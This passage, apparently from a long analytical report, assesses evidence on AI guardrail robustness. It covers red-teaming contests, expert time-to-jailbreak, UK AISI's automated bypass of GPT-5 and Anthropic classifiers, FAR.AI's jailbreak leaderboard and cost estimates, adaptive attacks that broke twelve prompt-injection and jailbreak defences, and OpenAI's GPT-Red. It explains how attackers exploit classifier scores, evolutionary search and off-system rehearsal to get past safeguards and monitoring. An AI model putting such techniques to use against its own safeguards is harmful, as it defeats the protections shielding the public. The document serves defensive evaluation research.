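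These rates are averages over novices and experts, so they are a poor measure of what the best attackers could do. The top five participants each finished with 924 unique breaks, so Gray Swan ranked them by speed. The identical totals suggest that they had nothing left to break. For attackers this good, the strongest and weakest models probably differed only in how long they took to break.

Attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed by the user. The first kind is prompt injection in the sense used earlier, and the second is closer to a jailbreak. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives a combined rate of 12.7%, but 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only about 3.4%. The two rates must use different denominators or ways of averaging.

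Depending on the scenario, a program, a panel of three AI models or both decided whether an attempt had succeeded. Participants could appeal against a rejection, first to a stronger model and eventually to a person at AISI. They had no reason to appeal when the judges wrongly accepted an attempt, as happened with "week-end", so the remaining errors probably inflate the number of successes. According to the rules in Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming*, $10,000 of the prize pool went to people who found harmless requests that the models refused.

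Attacks that people had worked hard to find were easy to reuse. The researchers selected 4,700 of them and replayed them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. A single attempt broke the rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and with ten attempts the rate was close to 100% for most models. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones. The time it takes to discover an attack is therefore a poor guide to the effort a second attacker needs, at least until developers block the attack.

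A later Gray Swan competition tested only prompt injection. Gray Swan's *Latest News* reports 464 participants and more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, worked on the analysis. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that at least one attack succeeded against each model.

### How long experts need

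UK AISI has its own specialists attack guardrails and measures how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems that came out six months apart. The specialists broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known method, but the second took them over seven hours and required a new method. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

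The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison involves only two systems, and UK AISI doesn't say who made them. If they came from different companies, some of the gap could reflect how much each invested in its defences.

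In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Xander Davies says his team could take anywhere from about 30 minutes to about five hours to jailbreak recent models from different developers. One model took about five hours for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. That thirtyfold difference within a single model is almost as large as the 40-fold difference in the announcement, so a general claim that guardrails are improving could be true for biological weapons but badly wrong for fraud.

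Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric". His team had been attacking frontier models for two years, and the seven hours don't account for what it had already learned. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. Davies also says attackers' methods have become more sophisticated as defences have improved, so the same defence might take a different number of hours to break a year later.

AISI's results also give a reason not to add up hours from different people. Participants in Anthropic's bug bounty spent thousands of hours without producing a universal jailbreak, while AISI's specialists needed about seven hours for one of the harder systems they describe. The systems and pass rules differed, so the figures are not directly comparable. Even so, an hour from a specialist with two years of practice and a collection of past attacks is probably worth many hours from a newcomer. A developer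 that reports only total hours leaves out the testers' experience, which is one of the main things readers need to interpret the total.

### Security theatre

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six red-teaming exercises, on systems including GPT-4, Bing Chat and early versions of Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found that developers and researchers disagreed about what red-teaming was, who should do it and what counted as success. They describe offering red-teaming as the answer to every worry about AI as security theatre, a term for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer.

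Many of the exercises had vague goals, such as finding any kind of "harmful" behaviour. Crowdworkers typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task. Some testers with limited time kept returning to the same subject because it easily produced bad answers, so harder subjects may have gone untested. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of what testers had found, and none of the organisations disclosed the full cost.

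All six exercises found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Developers may have fixed the problems first, which would justify release, but Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell whether the fixes were adequate because the developers published so little about them. They also note a conflict of interest, since internal testers may never recommend blocking a release. Outside testers might, but they usually have no power to stop one.

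Feffer and colleagues object to treating any exercise called red-teaming as proof of safety, which is a narrower criticism than the phrase "security theatre" suggests. In every case they studied, red-teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They had to rely on public accounts, and they acknowledge that developers may do better work in private. They propose a list of questions to settle before testing, including what risk is acceptable and whether testers have the resources a real attacker would have.

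Paid contests answer several of these complaints. CAISI argues that they better measure how a defence will hold up against real adversaries, because participants keep looking for new attacks while a fixed test becomes outdated. A contest is also hard to describe as theatre when its result embarrasses the organiser. In February 2025, Anthropic offered $30,000 to anyone who could beat its classifiers. Participants beat them, and Anthropic published the result and paid out $55,000.

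A contest provides better evidence if it pays for success, because testers on an hourly wage earn the same whether or not they find anything. The payment also has to reward the kind of success that would worry the developer. In Anthropic's bug bounty, an answer with half the detail of an unguarded model's was enough to earn a reward, so participants had little reason to look for anything stronger. A published pass rule makes it harder to redefine success afterwards, though the organiser may still have to make judgements, as Anthropic did when it decided which of the four winning methods were universal.

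Even more important, the tested system should resemble the one customers will use. The main weakness of the 2024 result is that its classifiers refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so nobody would deploy them. Anthropic's post doesn't give a refusal rate for the exact system in the public demonstration, but it describes an improved version that increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. Both systems dealt with chemical weapons. If the public attacked something similar to the improved version, the four successes in February are better evidence about a usable guardrail than the months without a success in 2024.

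Contest results should also affect what the developer releases, and there is less evidence that they do. Anthropic said it would use what it learned from the demonstration to improve the classifiers before deploying them. This is better than releasing them unchanged, but weaker than promising to delay deployment until an improved version had passed the same test. Without that promise, a developer can run an honest contest, see its system broken, make some changes and release a version that nobody outside the company has tried to break.

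The size of a contest's prize roughly indicates what kind of attackers the contest represents. An unclaimed $15,000 prize suggests that entrants couldn't find a universal jailbreak with the effort they were willing to make for that sum, but a criminal group or a government might spend far more. A claimed prize is easier to interpret. Anthropic announced a $20,000 prize for a universal jailbreak on 5 February 2025, and a team of two won it within five days.

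## What automated search measures

Automated search can find prompts that get past a guardrail without an explanation of why they work. If an odd word order brings the model's reply closer to the content the guardrail is meant to block, the program keeps that wording and tries variations on it, even if no human red-teamer would have thought to try it.

Automated searches for jailbreaks repeatedly propose candidates, score them, and keep the better ones. Scoring lets a search achieve much more than the same number of unconnected attempts, because small gains add up, whereas a near miss in the repeated-sampling studies had no effect on the next attempt. The result of a search therefore depends on how many attempts the program can make and how much information it gets from each one.

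### Attempts and feedback

At one try per second, testing every combination on a twelve-digit combination lock would take more than 30,000 years. With feedback, such as a click whenever a digit is right, someone could set the digits one at a time and open the lock in at most 120 tries, or two minutes.

A classifier that returns a score with each block helps an automated attack program improve its attempts. If one request scores 0.97 for harmfulness and a slightly different one scores 0.94, the program can keep the second, even though the classifier blocked both. If the system reveals only whether it blocked the request, each reply carries at most one bit of information, and usually far less, because a predictable reply carries little information. When a guardrail blocks 999 of every 1,000 candidates, the average reply carries about 0.01 bits. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by UK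 AISI in February 2026, reports that this lack of feedback stops most older search methods and that randomly generated text fails even against basic classifiers.

AI companies can't hide everything about their guardrails, because customers need to know when a request has been blocked. Anthropic's API has a field that identifies when a classifier blocked a request. This helps software developers whose legitimate requests fail, but an attacker can also use it to see which layer stopped an attempt.

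Search methods differ mainly in how they choose the next attack to try. Gradient-based search uses a model's internal calculations to estimate which small changes to an input would make a harmful answer more likely. In model-written search, one language model writes attacks on another and revises them based on the replies. Evolutionary search keeps a population of attacks, alters and combines the most successful, and discards the rest. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it when its attacks do well.

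Andy Zou and colleagues published the best-known gradient-based method in 2023, and *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (FAR.AI, 2024) still treated it as the state of the art. The method needs access to a model's internals, which developers of commercial systems keep private, so testers of those systems usually rely on methods that need only the model's replies. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, used an attacking model to test Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests, compared with ten in Anthropic's invited bug bounty.

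Attacks that respond to refusals can also change which models look safest. Cisco, a networking company that sells AI security products, compared single prompts with conversations in which the attacker adapts. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes a test of 15 closed models with roughly 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks. According to Cisco's *proprietary problems*, the attack success rate rose from 2.19% for single prompts to 11.16% for conversations with Claude Opus 4.5, and from 2.74% to 24.68% with GPT-5.4. For all three of Amazon's Nova models, however, multi-turn attacks succeeded less often than single prompts, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of any model tested, at about 8%.

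The Nova results seem odd at first because an adaptive attacker can always go back to the single prompts that worked. The most likely explanation is that Cisco's conversations left those prompts out. A low success rate can therefore mean either that the guardrail is strong or that the search tried the wrong attacks, and one search isn't enough to tell which. The rate also depends partly on chance. Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attack success rate applies to one testing session and may not be reproducible, and suggest using the results of repeated runs as the benchmark.

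### UK AISI's automated attack

In February 2026, UK AISI reported that a fully automated attack had defeated the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guarded models including Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its earlier bug bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak, which nobody had met.

The attack took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's classifiers, and about 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's. One person sending a message a minute for eight hours a day would need almost four years to send 660,000, but the users in Anthropic's public demonstration had more than 800,000 chats in a week. The comparison is loose because the systems and requests differed, but it suggests that automated search has an advantage beyond the number of attempts. A program can use every reply to decide what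 to try next, whereas the participants worked mostly on their own and repeated each other's failures.

UK AISI tested the resulting jailbreaks on biological misuse questions that the program had not used during its search. It scored each answer by checking for specific technical details, so the percentages are not attack success rates. The average score was 75.6% for OpenAI's system and 25.5% for Anthropic's, which rose to 68% when the researchers added some basic prompting.

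The prices of $330 and $210 leave out most of what the attack would cost a newcomer. AISI's specialists spent months developing the method. A researcher at a leading AI company then needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help, and a few weeks of that person's salary would be far more than $330. AISI also used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. The companies would probably have closed ordinary accounts after repeated blocks, so a real attacker would have needed a supply of new ones.

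Only the attack on the classifiers was "fully automated". To get past the models' own refusals, AISI used a basic jailbreak that a person had found. AISI says such jailbreaks are much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers, so this is a small qualification.

The result shows that the months without a universal jailbreak in the invited contest were a poor guide to what a well-equipped attacker could do. AISI acknowledges that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with smaller budgets, so the result doesn't show that a novice could bypass them. AISI withheld its code, its attack text and some details of the method because working code, if someone released it, could quickly reduce the expertise an attack requires.

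A jailbreak that gets past a classifier may still be of little use if it makes the model's answers worse. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested AISI's method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 with 25 harmful biology prompts. Between 92% and 100% of the jailbroken queries got past the latest deployed classifier, depending on the model, and the models lost less than 5% of their measured capability. The classifier judged each exchange separately, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work against monitoring across requests, which AISI recommends as a defence.

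### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard covers more developers than AISI's study but uses much simpler automation. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes its toolkit of 67 attack components, most of them adapted from public sources. A program randomly assembled 1,000 attacks from these components, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. All 1,500 attacks were static.

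The targets were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Testing every attack on all 360 would have cost too much, so the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it worked on fewer than half. Attacks that passed this stage and a larger one were tested on all 72 requests in the domain. An attack counted as universal if it reached FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold in at least one domain. The counts below are therefore numbers of attacks, out of 1,000 or 500, not harmful answers.

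| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Average cost of each one found at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | none found |

The totals depend on how many attacks of each kind FAR.AI chose to run, so the two percentages are more informative. The percentages also show a difference between the models that barely appears when the requests are sent without an attack. When Timm and colleagues sent each of the 360 requests ten times this way, Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none. A developer that ran only this test could have reported that all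 four models refused more than 95% of the requests.

Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks is good evidence that they are rare among attacks of this kind. By the rule of three, probably fewer than 0.3% of the random combinations are universal. But the toolkit can build more than 100 million combinations, so even a rate that low could leave up to 300,000 undiscovered.

### Random and expert-guided attacks

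An expert-guided attack was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal against Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red-teamer did not tailor the attacks to either model. Most of the advantage seems to come from consistently using components that have worked well before and leaving out those that rarely help. Expert-guided attacks were also more likely than random ones to work in three or more domains.

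Timm and colleagues argue that the expert made better use of weaknesses that random search had already exposed, rather than finding new kinds. They point out that the two methods' success rates rose and fell together across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean an identical order). But the design made this outcome likely, because the expert had to use the same components as the random program and spread the attacks evenly across the same 23 basic strategies. Someone free to invent a new strategy might have found a weakness that no combination of the 67 components could expose.

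The results also don't show that people are better at this than programs, because FAR.AI compared an expert's informed choices with a program's random ones. The program's results showed which components raised the success rate, but it never used them to choose later attacks. A program that used them to choose the next 500 attacks could probably have matched some of the expert's advantage.

Although nobody steered the random search, it found 63 jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 because it combined components that people had discovered over years of work. By contrast, AISI found random text useless against classifiers.

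### What the systems blocked

Neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro had any universal jailbreaks in biology. The systems rejected at least 80% (Grok) and 97% (Gemini) of plain biological requests before the model began to answer. Gemini rejected none of the plain requests about explosives, cyberattacks, or radiological and nuclear weapons at that stage, and it had universal jailbreaks in all three domains. The companies appear to use separate filters for biology and rely mostly on the model's own refusals elsewhere.

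Defences other than blocking requests before the model sees them can also work. Claude Fable 5's system rejected every plain request at that stage. GPT-5.6 Sol's rejected at most about 20% of plain requests on chemical weapons, explosives, or radiological and nuclear weapons, yet no attack was universal in those domains. Some other part of OpenAI's defences must have stopped the attacks.

The zeros in biology are less certain than they look, because FAR.AI's automated graders tended to miss harmful answers. In a sample of 600 answers labelled by humans, the graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers but missed 23.6% of the harmful ones, including a third of those in biology. Some biology attacks that should have counted as universal may therefore have fallen short of the threshold, although the search still found ten against the older Grok 4.3 with expert guidance. Grading errors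 are unlikely to explain the zeros for the two strongest systems. After a second review, the human labellers found no harmful answers in 200 randomly chosen replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, close predecessors of the models that FAR.AI ranked.

The leaderboard measures whether a model gives specific, relevant help with a harmful request. It doesn't directly measure whether the help is accurate or how much it would add to what an attacker could already do. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. He is right that the test is limited, but 249 universal jailbreaks would be hard to dismiss as trivial. The 72 requests per domain were all about weapons or cyberattacks, and an attack had to work on at least 54 of them to count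 as universal.

More seriously, FAR.AI did not measure false positives, so the ranking doesn't show how much of customers' legitimate work each guardrail blocks.

### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 figures by dividing what it spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. They imply that it spent roughly $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker may need only one jailbreak, and the first can cost more than the average. If many successful attacks are variations on one idea, they are close together in the space of possible attacks, and a random search takes longer to find the first.

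Timm and colleagues estimated that, excluding biology, a first success cost between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. These estimates assume a random search in which the attacker tests each candidate briefly and pays for a full test only if it looks promising. Testing every candidate fully would cost roughly 5 to 11 times as much.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), makes attacks sound cheaper than the technical report supports. It describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain tested, but $58 is the average cost of an attack that was universal in at least one domain, and none was universal in biology. The announcement also gives $24 as the price of reaching Grok's weakest domain, cyber, while the technical report's estimate for a first success there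 is $206.

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the published price is "more than $14,200". This is a 95% lower bound based on the rule of three, not the amount FAR.AI spent on its failed attacks. If a universal jailbreak exists among the attacks the toolkit can build, someone searching at random should expect to spend at least that much to find it. The bound rises with the number of failed attacks, so another 1,000 failures would have produced a higher price for the same models. FAR.AI gives the same figure for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it also found no universal jailbreak.

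FAR.AI's headline claim that the cost varies "over a hundredfold" comes from dividing this bound by an average. If both figures are instead the estimated cost of a first success, the gap is at least 69 to 139 times for Grok 4.5 and at least 24 to 46 times for Gemini 3.1 Pro, again excluding biology. The gap is large in all of these calculations, and the ranking stayed the same when the researchers varied their assumptions.

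All of these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The lower bound also applies only to this kind of search. AISI's adaptive attack cost $330 in queries against classifiers that had withstood months of human testing. FAR.AI did not run such an attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and its $14,200 figure does not predict what one would cost.

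Automated search mostly measures how easy a jailbreak is to find, rather than how dangerous it is. The Frontier Model Forum's draft rating framework for cyber jailbreaks scores severity and likelihood separately, according to Tom's Hardware. Severity depends on how much capability a jailbreak adds and how widely it works, while likelihood depends on how easy it is to find and use. A $58 jailbreak that yields only what a search engine would find should worry a developer less than a $14,000 one that gives real help with a weapon.

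### Why the Minimal Standard is a floor

There is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work or to compare them between models, as the research organisation GovAI points out in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. To address this problem for weapons and cyberattacks, FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. Under the standard, no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks should reliably get a model to give practical help in those fields.

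FAR.AI calls this a floor because failing it is much more informative than passing it. The attacks are widely accessible, and more than one leading developer already runs publicly described defences that stop them, so a model that fails is less secure than known methods could make it. Passing shows only that the model withstood a sample of static attacks in five domains. It may still fail against a new method, an adaptive search, or a person with a better idea.

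Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks partly because of cost. These attacks repeatedly query a live system, which is affordable for a handful of requests, but they considered it prohibitively expensive across thousands of attack combinations and hundreds of requests. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust systems, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. The standard is so least informative about the models that do best on it. For example, it can't distinguish Claude Fable 5 from GPT-5.6 Sol, though it can distinguish Claude Fable 5 from Grok 4.5.

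A low standard is still useful, because attackers can choose which model to attack. If three developers block a request and a fourth doesn't, an attacker can go to the fourth, so raising the weakest system to a modest level may prevent more harm than making the strongest one stronger. FAR.AI thinks developers with weaker safeguards could reach that level without new research. It credits the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent that July.

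The standard will need regular revision to remain a useful minimum. Before publication, FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version of its report so that they could fix the weaknesses, and a developer could now train its classifiers on combinations of the listed components. That would stop some real attacks, but it would improve the developer's score more than its resistance to attacks outside the list. FAR.AI therefore plans to update both the attacks and the ranking.

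Developers have since replaced the models that FAR.AI tested in July, so the July ranking may no longer hold. Gray Swan's later tracker covers successors including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan still found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

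## People and search tested on the same defences

A common argument against relying on human red-teaming is that a defence that passes it will still fail against automated search. It assumes that people and programs try different inputs, that the developer fitted the defence to what people tried and left it weaker elsewhere, and that the program gets enough attempts, with enough feedback from each, to find the weak places. In the bookshop example, the owner would have blocked every kind of question the staff thought of, but the niece's program would get a murderer's name with a kind they hadn't considered.

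Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Attacker Moves Second* that algorithms that needed little compute broke the defences of image classifiers far more effectively than any person could. The first automated attacks on language models, however, were slow and compute-intensive, and human experts routinely did better.

A direct test of the argument would take a defence that capable people had tried hard to break without success, then run an automated attack on it under the same pass rule. The closest example is Anthropic's classifiers, which withstood the invited bug bounty before UK AISI's automated attack broke them. But people had also beaten a version of them in the public demonstration, a year before AISI reported its attack, which weakens the case as support for the argument.

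### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Those evaluations typically used a fixed list of old attacks, or a general-purpose search program that nobody had adapted to the defence. For each defence, Nasr's team picked the attack they considered most likely to work and adapted it. The table shows the share of test scenarios or harmful requests on which their programs succeeded.

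| Kind of defence | Success under automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| Wording added to the model's instructions | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, 95% or more; RPO, 98% |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers and StruQ, 100%; MetaSecAlign, 96% |
| A separate detector (tested with Gemini 2.5 Pro) | PromptGuard, 94%; Protect AI and Model Armor, 90%; PIGuard, 71% |
| A hidden check that attackers aren't supposed to know about | MELON, 76%, or 95% if the program knew the design; Data Sentinel, every case |

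MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks. Data Sentinel's had reported that it missed almost nothing.

The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and didn't try to measure how hard each defence was to break. In many cases, the defences don't seem to have been very hard to break. The researchers' evolutionary search could make up to 800 queries per scenario, but where it succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defence.

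Nasr and colleagues' results for GPT-5 Mini show that a static test can be misleading. A standard fixed attack never worked on this model, with or without a defence, but the adaptive search broke the undefended model in 75% of scenarios. A developer could have added any of the tested defences, run the fixed attack and reported a perfect score that the defence had not contributed to. Spotlighting and PIGuard did seem to help against search, reducing its success rate to 47% and 49% respectively. But PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the system completed from 72% to 54%. They believe the search would break GPT-5 Mini more often with a larger budget, though they didn't test this.

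This is strong evidence that passing a static test is a poor predictor of whether a defence will withstand adaptive attacks. It is much weaker evidence for the argument about human testing, because these defences hadn't passed a serious human test before the programs broke them. People also broke these defences when Nasr and colleagues invited them to try.

### Hundreds of people against one program

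People attacked the defences in an online contest with 40 challenges, $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. In each challenge, participants tried to attack an AI agent through prompt injection, and they beat all 40. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they didn't know which model they faced or that a defence might be in place. A $200 prize for the shortest working attack on each challenge gave them a reason to keep looking after a first success.

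Nasr and colleagues compared the contest participants with the evolutionary search on the 29 scenarios that both had covered. The search succeeded in 69% of them and the participants in all of them. The researchers conclude that developers can't yet rely entirely on automated methods to expose weaknesses.

The two percentages reflect unequal efforts. A scenario counted as a success for people if anyone broke it. Suppose 200 people try a scenario and each has a 2% chance of success. If their chances are independent, there is a 98% chance that at least one succeeds. The program had only one run at each scenario, and its results varied a lot from run to run. If it had a 69% chance on every scenario, three independent runs would break about 97% of them. If it could never break some scenarios, extra runs would add much less. Nobody did those extra runs, so it's unclear how much of the gap reflects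 human ability and how much reflects the number of people.

Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, only about two scenarios more than the program, which beat the other two people. Even in this comparison effort wasn't equal, because people worked harder on some scenarios than on others. The program also received the detectors' confidence scores, an advantage the contestants didn't have.

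People's success rate per submission is no better as a measure. In 17 of the 30 combinations of defence and model that the paper lists, people succeeded more often per submission with the defence than without it. The people who attempted the defended version were probably more skilled, or had practised on the undefended version first. The defences themselves are unlikely to have helped attackers that much.

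OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reported the opposite result. OpenAI trained an attacking model, also called GPT-Red, against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time. The training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest runs of this type. OpenAI then recreated the scenarios of a prompt injection contest from late 2025 and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

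Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe this in the technical paper as a comparison of average attack success rates. So the human figure probably reflects a typical attack from the contest, whereas Nasr and colleagues credited people with the best attack anyone found. GPT-Red could also test its attacks on GPT-5.1 and revise them before submitting one. When an ordinary GPT-5.5 had to write a single attack without any testing, it did about as well as people. Wallace and colleagues add in a footnote that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every way, because people might come up with scenarios or kinds of attack that it wouldn't.

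The two results are compatible because a good program can far outperform the average contestant and still miss attacks that someone in a group of hundreds will find. A company worried about one opportunistic criminal should compare the program with the average contestant, but a company with hundreds of millions of users should compare it with the whole group, since it also faces many potential attackers.

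### Scale AI's 2024 study

Both of those comparisons concern prompt injection. An older one covers jailbreaks, and its results count against relying on automated tests. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested four defences built on Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, with 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Six automated attacks each had to succeed with one message, while Scale AI's red-teamers could hold a conversation. Most of the red-teamers had tested at least three leading models before release. Up to three of them tried each request, working separately for at most 30 minutes each.

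Scale AI tested three of the four defences against both people and six automated attack programs. People's success rate on these was between 19.6 and 65.4 percentage points higher than the combined rate for all six programs. Scale AI could test the fourth defence, Gray Swan's closed system Cygnet, only against people. People succeeded on 70.4% of requests against it, although its developers had reported 0% for automated attacks. People's successful attempts took an average of 13 to 17 minutes, depending on the defence.

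The researchers pooled the programs' results too, counting a request as broken if any of the six succeeded, so pooling can't explain this gap. Two of the programs could even use the models' internal calculations. The more likely explanation is that people could build up to a request gradually, since nearly 92% of their successes on these requests took more than one message. But the study didn't limit people to one message or let programs hold conversations, so its results don't show how much of the gap came from conversation and how much from being human. Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two rates.

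Later work has removed much of the gap. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker broke Circuit Breakers, which the 2024 study had tested under the name RR, on every HarmBench request they tried. Automated attackers can now also hold conversations, as Cisco's did in its tests of commercial models. The 2024 result reflected the limits of the programs used at the time, and today's programs will probably look just as limited in a couple of years, so passing an automated test shows only that a defence withstood the search methods of that year.

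### Do people and programs try different inputs?

People and automated attacks sometimes succeed in different cases. Cygnet resisted automated attacks better than Circuit Breakers did, but Li and colleagues found that people broke it more often. Programs also had more trouble than people with some types of request, including those involving harassment. Conversely, an early version of GPT-Red found a class of prompt injection that OpenAI's researchers hadn't seen before and that succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. Another research group discovered it independently at about the same time.

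However, the inputs that people and programs produce are becoming more alike. Older search methods often produced apparent nonsense, whereas many newer ones use language models that learned from human writing. The successful attacks that Nasr and colleagues print are in readable English, and many look so ordinary that a detector couldn't catch them without also blocking a lot of legitimate text. FAR.AI's results for random and expert-guided attacks were also closely correlated, although its expert had to work with the same components as the program.

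Even if a program tries the same kinds of input as people, it can find one that they missed by trying a thousand times as many. When a guardrail withstands human red-teaming, that result doesn't show how thoroughly the testers covered those kinds of input, and the hours they spent are a poor measure of it.

### Did the developer fit the defence to human attacks?

Wallace and colleagues argue that the usual training data for robustness is too small. It comes from human red-teamers, language models instructed to attack, and real attacks on products. A model can quickly learn to resist the particular patterns in this data while remaining vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. The three defences in Nasr and colleagues' study that relied on training fit this account, since each failed at least 96% of the time. But their developers had trained them largely on attacks generated by programs, so overfitting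 affects defences built on automated attacks as well as those built on human ones.

GPT-5.6 is the best counterexample so far, because training it against a program also protected it from human attacks. OpenAI trained it on attacks from GPT-Red, and GPT-Red's success rate in the recreated contest scenarios then fell below 4%. When the researchers replayed the attacks that people had written for the contest, GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. One attack had appeared to succeed, but that was a grading error.

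The result is limited because the human attacks were a fixed set written to target older models. The figure of under 4% was also measured against the same attacker that supplied the training data, so it may not hold for a different one. The researchers kept some of the hardest material out of training by using only the weaker half of a set of attacks and no software-writing tasks. On this material, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test. This is a large improvement on unseen inputs, but many attacks would still succeed.

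OpenAI says the training didn't reduce the model's ordinary abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests. If that holds up outside the company, developers can make this premise largely untrue by training against strong search, at least for prompt injection. The premise would then reasonably describe only developers who patch whatever their testers find.

### Does the searcher have enough attempts and feedback?

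In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues gave an attacking model the same number of queries with and without feedback. The model did better when it could see the result of each attempt before writing the next, and the advantage was largest when the number of queries was high.

An attacker may also be able to get feedback without touching the real system. OpenAI's office has a vending machine run by an AI agent, which Andon Labs built. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of the agent and then attacked the real one. It achieved all three of its goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to have the machine order an item worth over $100 and sell it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. Anyone monitoring the real machine would have seen little or none of the practice.

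Most of these experiments, though, gave the attacker more information than commercial products give outsiders. GPT-Red often received the target model's probabilities for particular words, and sometimes a record of everything the target did after reading the attack. A vending machine is also easier to simulate than a company's private safety classifiers, which an outsider can only query.

More attempts don't help indefinitely either. Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search had 800 queries per scenario but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. They suspect that exploring many directions at once would make better use of the remaining queries. The number of queries therefore doesn't fully describe an attack budget, since 800 attempts to develop one idea can achieve less than 100 attempts at each of eight.

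### Two verdicts on GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2026, two outside organisations tested the guardrails of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks with its search, but UK AISI found them in every round of its testing, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) confirms. AISI often needed only hours, and its jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them.

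| | FAR.AI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber | Cyber, for the jailbreaks that OpenAI describes |
| Access | The model's replies through the ordinary API | The reasoning of the system's safety monitor, the exact wording of its policy and live classifier labels |
| Attacks | 1,500, all fixed in advance | Developed over several rounds, often within hours |
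| Tasks | Chat requests, some with scripted follow-ups | Included long tasks in which the model worked as an agent |
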